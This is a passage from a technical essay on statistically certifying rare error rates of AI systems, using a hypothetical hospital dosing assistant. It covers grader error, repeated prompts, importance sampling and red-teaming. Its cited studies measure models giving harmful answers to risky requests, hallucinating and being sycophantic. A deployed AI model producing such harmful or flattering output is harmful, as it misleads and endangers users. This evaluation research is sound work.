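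The same problem arises when a hospital tests several models and buys the one with the best result. If ten models all have error rates exactly at the limit and fail independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 300,000 trials without a failure. The hospital would buy that model and report an upper bound that the tests do not justify.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap between the winner's score and its performance on new questions the winner's curse. The paper studies teams that try many prompts or programs with the same model and report the best score. In experiments with eleven openly available models, such reports could be too optimistic, and correcting for the selection could change whether the tuned version appeared better than the default. The paper's method therefore uses separate questions for the search and the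 final evaluation, and again separates choosing from scoring within the final evaluation.

The hospitals' simplest remedy is to choose a model on one set of questions and certify it with 300,000 new ones. They could instead divide the 5% among all ten models, but each model would then need about 530,000 clean trials to reach 99.5% confidence, or 5.3 million for all ten. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same division to exact bounds for AI agents that test themselves repeatedly on the same benchmark.

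### Many samples of one prompt

Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each is much cheaper than writing 300,000 questions. The repeats have some value because answers to the same question can vary. *User Beware* warns that this is a particular problem with drug doses for patients with acute kidney injury. But if the assistant always confuses two drugs with similar names, repeating a question about another drug 100 times will not reveal the error.

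Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of trials per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of trials that share a prompt. Repeats are as good as new prompts when ρ is 0 and add nothing when ρ is 1, because every repeat then gives the same result. The number of trials divided by the design effect is the equivalent number of independent trials. The table shows 300,000 clean trials with ρ = 0.5.

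| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 5.5 | 54,500 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 50.5 | 5,940 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 600 | 1 in 200 |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the spread of an average. A clean test also contains no failures from which to estimate ρ. Counting each prompt only once is the cautious solution. With 3,000 clean prompts, this gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 for any ρ.

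Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent trials. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on variants of school problems with different names and numbers. The correlation ρ between results on variants of the same template was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from only ten templates, they provided about as much information as 13 independent problems, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.04. Testers can estimate ρ from a pilot study or earlier results, but Qiu cautions that it depends on both the model and the benchmark. Dosing questions that differ only in the patient's age may well be closer to the mathematics variants than to the programming tasks.

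In *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026) tested GPT-5.3 three times on each of 60 invented cases of abnormal cervical screening. When instructed to follow the relevant guideline, the model made no unsafe major errors in 180 answers. If those 180 trials were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate. After adjusting for the repeats, Eroğlu and Eroğlu report an interval of 94% to 100% for the share of answers without such an error. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 6%, about what 60 independent trials would give.

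*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly tested four models on 90 prompts about risky subjects such as fraud and weapons. An ordinary test used three replies per prompt, and a deeper test used 100, or 9,000 per model, with the randomness setting at zero. Another model graded the replies and counted as failures any that were harmful or incoherent, or that did not clearly refuse a harmful request. Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on the ordinary test, but 19.5% and 7.8% of their replies failed in the deeper test.

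Repeating prompts is a good way to find those that fail only occasionally. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of giving three replies with no failures, but less than a 1% chance of giving 100. Three replies per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only less precisely, so the number of repeats doesn't explain the whole difference in Broadwater's results. Under Broadwater's scoring rule, Gemma's results in the deeper test correspond to a score of about 0.88, well below 0.978. Something else, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the two tests.

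Broadwater treats the replies as independent for simplicity and warns that this may understate the uncertainty. If ρ were 0.5, the 9,000 replies would be equivalent to about 180 independent trials. Broadwater also suggests that testers can stop when the estimated failure rate settles, usually after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. This rule may work for failure rates of several per cent, but not for the dosing assistant. At one failure in 100,000 answers, testers would more likely than not see no failures in 69,000 trials, so the estimate would stay at zero and appear settled.

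Rewording a question does not always create a new trial either. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that shared authorship or a shared "prompt lineage" can invalidate the exact bound. If a developer asks a language model to rewrite 3,000 dosing questions in 100 ways each, the hospitals should count the result as closer to 3,000 trials than 300,000.

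### Separate claims for subgroups

In the earlier example of a general hospital, newborns account for 0.5% of questions, so 300,000 representative trials include only about 1,500 newborn questions. If none of those trials fails, the upper bound on the error rate for newborns is one in 500, which is 200 times the overall target. The assistant in that example, which fails on one newborn question in 1,000, would have a 22% chance of answering all 1,500 without a failure.

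The hospitals need 300,000 trials about newborns to make the same claim for newborns as for everyone else. Collecting that many from ordinary use would take 60 million questions, or six years of the assistant's work, so testers would have to select newborn questions deliberately. Separate claims for five patient groups would require 1.5 million trials in total.

The confidence level needed for each group depends on how the hospitals use the results. If they approve the assistant only when all five groups pass, 95% confidence per group is enough, because an assistant that is unsafe for even one group has at most a 5% chance of approval. But this rule makes it more likely that a good assistant will be rejected. An assistant ten times better than the target in every group passes all five zero-failure tests only 22% of the time. If the hospitals instead approve the assistant group by group and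 want 95% confidence that every approval is right, they need 99% confidence in each group. That takes about 460,000 trials per group without a failure, or 2.3 million in all.

Existing tests are small, and their subgroups are even smaller. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a test on 213 randomly sampled prescriptions, of which only 11 had an inappropriate dose. Even if a model had caught all 11, the upper bound on its rate of missed dosing problems would be 24%.

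Separate claims for different types of error require less testing, because testers can check the same answer for several types. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a separate upper bound for each critical error in reading financial documents, such as a wrong amount or currency, with a limit that the system's user chooses. The hospitals could similarly set one limit for all confident wrong doses and a stricter one for doses at least ten times too high. A stricter limit of one in a million would require 3 million clean trials, which could also be used to test the limit on all wrong doses.

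## When the grader errs more often than the system

The dosing target requires 300,000 trials without an error, which can be confirmed only if the grader judges every answer correctly. If the assistant errs once in 100,000 answers, even a very good grader will probably make more mistakes than the assistant. Experts can remove false alarms by rechecking each flagged answer, but missed errors are harder to catch because nobody rechecks the answers the grader passed.

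### What a count of flags measures

A grader's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of confident errors that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of all other answers that it flags. If the assistant's failure rate is *p*, the flags come from a share *p* of answers that are errors and a share 1 − *p* that are not, so the rate of flags is

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the dosing assistant makes exactly one error per 100,000 answers, and its grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000. In 300,000 answers, the grader raises about 303 flags, of which about 3 are real errors. A perfect assistant would get about 300 flags, and one with ten times the permitted error rate would get about 327. Chance alone moves these counts by about 17 either way, so the number of flags is very little help in estimating the assistant's error rate.

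Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. It works well at ordinary failure rates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a grader that accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. The 95% intervals computed from its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy. After a correction based on 200 human-graded answers, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

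When the system makes one error in 100,000 answers, the correction needs an almost exact value of *f*. With 303 flags and the true value of *f*, 1 in 1,000, the corrected failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000. If the testers estimate *f* at 0.9 in 1,000, the corrected rate becomes 12 in 100,000, and if they estimate it at 1.1 in 1,000, the rate becomes minus 10 in 100,000. Experts would have to grade about 100,000 correct answers to bring the standard error of *f* down to 0.1 in 1,000.

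Those experts could have graded the assistant directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when a fixed number of human labels is better used to measure a model grader than to grade the system itself, under the favorable assumption that the grader then marks unlimited answers for free. By their formula, a grader that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers is worth using only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. The lower limit is about 1% for a grader that is right 99% of the time and about 0.1% for one that is right 99.9% of the time. For the dosing target, the grader would have to err less than about once in 100,000 answers. None of the seven model graders they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition there, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

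### Rechecking every flag

The usual remedy is to have a model grade all the answers and experts recheck only the ones it flags. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist could recheck 303 flagged answers in about 10 hours, while checking all 300,000 would take 10,000 hours.

If the experts judge correctly, the false alarms disappear, and the rate of confirmed errors is *s* × *p*. A test without a confirmed error therefore puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on *s* × *p*, and so an upper bound of 3/(*s* × *n*) on *p*.

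| Share of errors the grader catches | Upper bound after 300,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 1 in 100,000 | Time to recheck false alarms in the longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 hours |
| 90% | 1 in 90,000 | 333,000 | 11 hours |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 600,000 | 20 hours |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000,000 | 100 hours |

A grader that misses half the errors doubles the bound. Even then, testers can compensate by running more trials, which take little expert time. They could also tell the grader to flag anything slightly doubtful, which would raise both its sensitivity and the number of false alarms. But they need to know the sensitivity to choose a row of the table, and they can't learn it by rechecking flags.

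### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

To measure sensitivity, testers need answers they already know are confident errors. At the target rate, experts would have to grade about 10 million answers to find 100 such errors.

If the hospitals had 100 representative errors and the grader caught 90, the exact binomial method would put its sensitivity at 82% or more with 97.5% confidence. That leaves a 2.5% chance of error for the failure count, so the assistant would need about 448,000 clean trials. With only ten known errors, all caught, the lower bound would be 69% and the test would take 533,000 trials. Having fewer known errors therefore lengthens the test only modestly, but the calculation is valid only if those errors resemble the ones the assistant will make.

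Planted errors may be easier to catch than the system's real ones. A tester can take a correct dose and multiply it by ten, but a grader will probably spot that more easily than a plausible dose that ignores the patient's kidney function. Errors collected from another system are also a doubtful substitute. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two large models grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions, and calculated *s* − *f*, which is 0 when flags carry no information and 1 for a perfect grader. For Google's Gemma 4, the value was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Mistral Large showed a similar gap, with 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so blind spots shared by the two Gemma models can't be the whole explanation. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

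Unrelated models do make some of the same mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, asked models what "got full of ink" when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Most of them got it wrong, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If a grader believes the same falsehood as the assistant, it will pass the error every time, however many trials the testers run. (A second model that checks answers in live use has the same weakness.)

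Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader's errors can give the best model the lowest score. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the grader would get right, plus some more. Every additional right answer then contradicts the grader and lowers the model's score.

High agreement with experts doesn't rule any of this out. If the dosing assistant exactly met its target, a program that never flags anything would agree with the experts on 99.999% of the assistant's answers and still miss every error.

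Experts could instead recheck a random sample of the unflagged answers, which would reveal every kind of error the model misses. However, to show that fewer than one unflagged answer in 100,000 is wrong, they would have to recheck about 300,000 answers and find no errors, which is as much work as grading the assistant without a model.

### "Noisy but Valid"

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the grader's errors into the certification test itself. The test starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above a limit α, and the system passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. It has four steps:

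1. Experts and a model grade the same small sample. Comparing their verdicts gives estimates of *s* and *f*.
2. The testers convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags, α′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × α.
3. The model alone grades a much larger sample of *N* answers.
4. The system passes if its rate of flags is below α′ by a safety margin.

For 95% confidence, the margin is

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/*N* + α² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − α)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀]

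Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of errors and correct answers in the experts' sample. The first term under the root allows for chance variation in the large sample, and the other two allow for uncertainty about the grader. Feng and colleagues call the result a variance-corrected threshold.

Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 expert labels and 10,000 model-graded answers. Suppose the grader catches 90% of errors (*s*) and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers (*f*), and 25 of the 100 expert-graded answers are errors. A system at the 25% limit would then have 30% of its answers flagged, and the margin lowers the highest passing flag rate to 25%. The Rogan-Gladen correction converts that to a failure rate of 18.8%. With only the 100 expert labels, the system would need a measured failure rate of 17.9% or lower to pass, so the model grader helps slightly.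 If the testers knew *s* and *f* exactly, 24.1% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the advantage of knowing them the "Oracle Gap", and none of the practical methods they tested closed it.

They also work out when their test is more likely than direct human labelling to pass a good system. For a dosing assistant close to its limit and a grader with 90% sensitivity, this requires a false-alarm rate below about 7 in a million. If the assistant is ten times better than the target, even a grader without false alarms would need a sensitivity above 99%, because the experts' sample would contain so few errors from which to estimate that sensitivity.

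The grader in the dosing example wrongly flags 1,000 of every million correct answers. If experts label 300,000 answers to measure this false-alarm rate and the grader then grades an unlimited number, even a perfect assistant would pass the test only about 7% of the time. The same assistant would always pass a zero-failure test on the experts' 300,000 labels. Raising its chance of passing the grader-based test to 50% would take about 33 million expert labels.

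The guarantee is also weaker for rare errors. Feng and colleagues describe the limit on false approvals as valid in finite samples, but their theorem adds error terms that shrink only with the square roots of the sample sizes, including *n*₁. For an assistant at the dosing limit, 300,000 expert labels would include about three errors, so the *n*₁ term may be large. They acknowledge that their normal approximation can be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement. Their method is more useful for failure rates of several per cent, where testers can also use it to find out whether misses or false alarms are the bigger problem.

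### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines expert grades with model grades, but without modelling how the grader errs. Suppose experts find errors in 5% of 1,000 answers. A model flags 7% of the same answers, so it overstates the rate by two percentage points. If it flags 6.5% of 100,000 other answers, the estimate is 6.5% − 2% = 4.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's grades less weight when they track the experts' grades poorly.

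In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, these methods usually passed more good systems than "Noisy but Valid" did, with the same limit on false approvals. A likely reason is that "Noisy but Valid" uses the expert labels only to measure the grader, while prediction-powered inference also uses them to estimate the failure rate directly.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using random samples of expert and model grades can do better than optimally weighted prediction-powered inference. At best, that method reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of grades. If the grader agrees with experts less often than the system is right, that fraction is at most one half. This limit applies to the dosing grader, which agrees with experts about 99.9% of the time, while the assistant is right 99.999% of the time. The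 squared correlation in this case is only 0.008, so the hospitals would save less than 1% of the expert labels.

Two-stage grading saves far more expert work than prediction-powered inference because the experts review the cases the grader flagged as suspicious. However, it requires the hospitals to assume a value for the grader's sensitivity, which prediction-powered inference does not. I expect most testers to accept this trade-off when failure rates are low, but the certificate should then state the assumed sensitivity and where it came from.

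Testers with too few known errors may be tempted to add extra ones to the experts' sample. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference, which assumes that errors are as common in that sample as in the main test. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if *s* and *f* stay the same. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead address scarce labels by restricting *s* and *f* to plausible ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence score. They accept some bias in exchange, which is reasonable for an estimate but awkward for a safety limit.

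### Wrong answer keys

Many benchmarks compare each answer with a key instead of using a model as the grader, but the key can be wrong too. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked questions from 15 older benchmarks on which the best models already scored close to 100%. One question in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2. Of 300 SVAMP questions, the researchers removed 27 as ambiguous or otherwise faulty and corrected the key for 3 more.

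In most of the 15 benchmarks, bad questions and wrong answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Real failures remained after the benchmarks were cleaned, and on most of them no model scored 100%.

The cleaning can miss errors for the same reason as two-stage grading. Vendrow and colleagues inspected a question only if at least one model's answer differed from the key, so they could not find a wrong key that matched every model's answer. They therefore describe their error counts as lower bounds.

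Developers can avoid some human slips by generating questions for which they can compute the answer, as Kim and colleagues did with their arithmetic templates, but a bug in the program can corrupt a whole category of answers. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that in a benchmark of medical calculations, a misspelt field name, "liver_diease", removed the points for liver disease from one risk score for every patient who had it. A correct calculation of that score would disagree with the key, while one that left out the liver disease could match it. Rechecking flagged answers would expose the correct answers marked wrong, but not the wrong answers marked correct.

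Models had also helped write that key. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators and GPT-4 extracted the clinical details from their notes before scripts computed the answers. If GPT-4 misread a note, a model that misread it in the same way would be marked correct. For the dosing assistant, pharmacists would need to check a sample of the key against the original patient records, including questions where the assistant and the key agree.

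## Sampling where failures are likely

In a zero-failure test, most of the 300,000 trials are routine questions that the assistant almost never gets wrong. Testers would see more failures if they asked a larger share of difficult questions, but the failure rate in the test would then be much higher than in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this difference. It can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to measure known kinds of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown kinds.

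### How importance sampling works

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of question *x* in the operational profile and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Statisticians call *Q* the proposal distribution. The tester draws *N* questions from *Q*, grades the answers and gives each failure a weight of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). A failure on a question that is ten times as common in the test as in real use therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials:

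estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other answer. The estimate is right on average if *Q*(*x*) is above zero for every question that can occur in real use and lead to a failure. This requirement is called the support condition.

In the general hospital of the earlier example, newborns account for 0.5% of questions. The assistant fails once in 1,000 questions about newborns and once in a million about everyone else, so its overall failure rate is 0.6 in 100,000. Suppose testers raise the share of newborn questions to 14%. Each failure on a newborn question then has a weight of 0.5/14, or 0.036, and any other failure has a weight of 99.5/86, or 1.16. If a million trials produce 140 failures on newborn questions and one other, the weights add up to about 6.2. Dividing by the million trials gives an estimate of 0.62 in 100,000.

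The table shows how many trials it takes to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate.

| Newborn share of test questions | Expected failures per million trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (as in real use) | 6 | 16.7 million |
| 14% | 141 | 3.7 million |
| 50% | 501 | 5.6 million |
| 83.4% | 834 | 16.7 million |
| 95% | 950 | 55 million |

When newborns make up 14% of the test cases, the test needs 4.5 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling. Higher shares produce more failures but worse estimates, because the test then includes fewer failures among other patients and each one gets a larger weight. At 95%, one such failure counts as almost 20. About one in six real failures occurs among these other patients, so no newborn share could reduce the number of trials by more than a factor of about six.

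Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two effects in a formula:

variance = (μ²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*]

Here μ is the true failure rate, *r* is the share of test trials that fail, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in real use. The first term shrinks as failures become more common in the test. The second is zero if the test makes every failure more common by the same factor. With a newborn share of 50%, the second term accounts for 96% of the variance.

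If the assistant always fails on some questions and never on others, the ideal proposal contains only the failing questions, in the same proportions as in real use:

*Q*\*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)/μ

Every trial would then fail and have a weight of exactly μ, so a single trial would give the true rate. Testers can only try to approximate this proposal, because to use it exactly they would already have to know μ and every failing question.

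If the assistant fails on a question only some of the time, the best proposal is proportional to *P*(*x*) times the square root of the failure probability. This rule gives the 14% in the table. Kim and colleagues give a formula without the square root, which is best only when the assistant either always or never fails on a given question. In the hospital example, their formula gives a newborn share of 83.4% and does not reduce the number of samples needed.

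### Where failures are concentrated

Kim and colleagues tested how concentrated failures are. They replaced the names and numbers in nine school arithmetic problems with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every version several times, and a trial counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong.

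In some problems, a single value of one variable accounted for more than 80% of a model's failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water part of a sugar-to-water ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons. In a harvest problem, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field's area was 35.

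Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. The method starts with every value of a variable equally likely. In each of ten rounds, it draws a batch of questions, keeps those the model gets wrong, and moves the probability of each value a tenth of the way towards that value's weighted share of the failures. The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible fractions, so it starts at about 3%. If it accounts for 82% of the failures in every round, its probability rises to 11% after the first round and about 55% after the tenth.

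The largest reduction in the number of trials was 156-fold, for Gemini on the harvest problem. But across the 17 combinations of model and problem that had enough failures to analyse, the median reduction was 4.6-fold and the second-largest was 17-fold, using the largest votes and drawing 10% of the trials from the original distribution. Each trial is a whole vote over 16 or 24 answers, depending on the model. The figures include only settings in which about 99% of repeated 99% intervals contained the true rate, which a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't check.

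The savings depended heavily on the size of the vote:

| Model and problem | Failure rate, 4 votes | Failure rate, 16 votes | Saving, 4 votes | Saving, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, harvest | 0.87% | 0.095% | 1.1 times | 156 times |
| Qwen, harvest | 0.44% | 0.31% | 5.4 times | 17 times |
| Qwen, fog over a city | 0.18% | 0.022% | 1.3 times | 5.3 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.1 times | none |

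Majority voting removes random errors, which differ from one answer to the next, but leaves systematic errors, which the model repeats. On the harvest problem, it removed 89% of Gemini's failures, and the rest were highly concentrated. Voting over more answers also brings failures closer to all-or-nothing, the case where the formula Kim and colleagues use is correct.

Importance sampling can also reveal differences between models that look equally good on a benchmark. On a problem about fish, with votes over 16 answers, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. The 2.4-fold difference mentioned earlier is between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen.

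The cross-entropy method needs some failures to learn from. In nine combinations of model and problem, Kim and colleagues saw no failures in 100,000 trials and could report only an ordinary upper bound. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, 17 times the dosing target. At the target rate, a first batch of 100,000 ordinary questions would often contain no failures.

The arithmetic templates also make the weights easy to calculate, because the tester knows the probability of every value. Nobody knows the exact probability of a question that a nurse types in free text. The hospitals would have to sort questions into groups by drug, age and kidney function, and estimate from their records how common each group is. (With another hospital's records, they could reweight the same results for its patients.)

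### Rare answers to a single question

A model's answers to the same question can vary, so it can also fail rarely on a single question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

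To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

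Angell and colleagues used the same method to measure hallucination in two models, with 20 leading questions such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an invented animal. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, because sycophancy was rarer than hallucination in these models. These results are only weak evidence about rare confident errors, since the questions invited hallucination. The researchers chose such questions because they could not have checked much rarer failures by ordinary sampling. Another language model graded the answers, and a mistake in grading a heavily weighted answer could distort an estimate.

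A rate for one question is also a poor guide to the rate for other questions, even similar ones. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. The hospitals would therefore have to sample both questions and answers, and they would need further assumptions to extrapolate from the test to millions of uses. They would also need the developer's help, because the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

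Yang and colleagues extended this approach to events as rare as one in a billion, using two small models. For the simplest events, which depended on whether particular tokens appeared, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting the training of the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate, estimates of these rarest events for the smaller model were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a system whose failure rate is close to the permitted limit.

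In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at fixed points to sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy answers from groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, then adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however they sort the answers, but poor sorting makes it less precise.

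### Failures the test never reaches

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a narrow error bar. Suppose the assistant also confuses two drugs with similar names, and so confidently gives a wrong dose in 2 of every 100,000 answers, but never in answers about newborns. Testers who know only about the newborn problem ask a million newborn questions and see about 1,000 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.005, so they estimate a failure rate of 0.5 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.53. The assistant appears to meet its target easily, although its true rate is at least 2.5 in 100,000.

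This test breaks the support condition. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing can happen even when the condition is met and every failure has some chance of appearing. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and a system fails when it is more than 4 standard deviations above the average or 3 below it. The true failure rate is 138 in 100,000. If testers sample from a bell curve centred on the upper limit, they will almost never reach the lower one, and their estimate will settle near 3 in 100,000.

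The estimate is still right on average because, in extremely rare cases, a test would include a failure at the lower limit with an enormous weight. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) points out that the sample variance can look well behaved until that happens. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that the weights seen in a test can't be used to certify that the test covers failures nobody has seen.

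Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method carries this risk. If the first failures it finds all involve newborns, later rounds include more questions about newborns and have fewer chances to reveal the confusion between drug names.

Drawing some questions from the operational profile is a partial safeguard. If a share α of trials comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from the operational profile, no failure can have a weight above 1/(1 − α), as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. With an even split, the largest possible weight is 2. In a million trials, the confusion between drug names would appear about ten times among the 500,000 ordinary questions. In 100,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that it would not appear among the 50,000 ordinary questions.

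Testers who know several ways a system can fail can target all of them. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives an example with four equally likely kinds of failure. A sampler aimed at one kind gave an estimate of about a quarter of the true failure probability, with a small reported error, while one that covered all four stayed within 2% of the true value. Covering the known kinds doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

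### From finding failures to certifying a rate

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It helps find kinds of failure that a targeted test should cover, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in real use. If pharmacists write 1,000 tricky questions and the assistant gets 50 wrong, the 5% depends on how tricky the pharmacists made the questions. As Yang and colleagues point out, an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. To estimate the rate in real use, the hospitals would need to know how common each kind of question is there and how often the assistant fails on it.

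The Norwegian assurance company DNV combines search and measurement in three stages, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes for vehicles, drones and robots:

1. **Find.** A statistical model predicts where safe conditions end and unsafe ones begin. Testers run new trials near the predicted boundary and update the model with the results.
2. **Target.** Testers draw part of the test from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from normal operation.
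3. **Certify.** They weight the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in normal operation.

The third stage needs a new formula because exact binomial bounds apply to plain counts, not weighted failures. Dietrich and colleagues, whose paper is the basis for the workflow, use

upper bound = *Z* + √(2*V* × ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7 × ln(2/β) × *W*/(3(*N* − 1))

*Z* is the weighted failure rate in the test, *V* is the sample variance of the weighted results, *W* is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the statistical confidence. The bound holds for any number of trials above one and does not rely on a normal approximation.

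Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. For a car that has to brake behind another, the failures lay in a small region, and the bound approached the true rate faster than an ordinary binomial bound did. For a drone that has to stay within a range of heights, the predicted region missed some failures. After a million trials, the upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary testing and a true rate of about 1.37%.

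Those failure rates are hundreds of times higher than the dosing target, and the formula is much less useful for very rare failures. Even if the dosing assistant made no errors, an evenly split test would need about 1.7 million trials to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 300,000 for the zero-failure test.

A better formula could reduce that number. But to rule out an unknown kind of failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the hospitals would still need about 300,000 ordinary questions without such a failure, in addition to the targeted questions. They could skip some of the ordinary questions only if they had other reasons to believe they knew every important way the assistant fails.

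DNV acknowledges that its certificates depend on assumptions, including that the simulator resembles the real system and that the testers have described normal operation correctly. For the dosing assistant, the second assumption means knowing how common each group of questions is. If 1% of questions are about newborns, rather than the assumed 0.5%, each failure on those questions should count twice as much, and the estimated failure rate rises from 0.6 to 1.1 in 100,000, just above the target.

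## Heavy tails in risk and in harm

The dosing assistant answers 10 million questions a year, so a test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly miss the riskiest ones. A few such questions could cause most of the wrong doses, and a few wrong doses could cause most of the harm. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if rare extreme values can make up most of the total. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to forecast from a small test how risky the riskiest questions are. The size of the harm is harder to forecast, because a system that passes a zero-failure test has not produced any harm to measure.

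### Forecasting the riskiest questions

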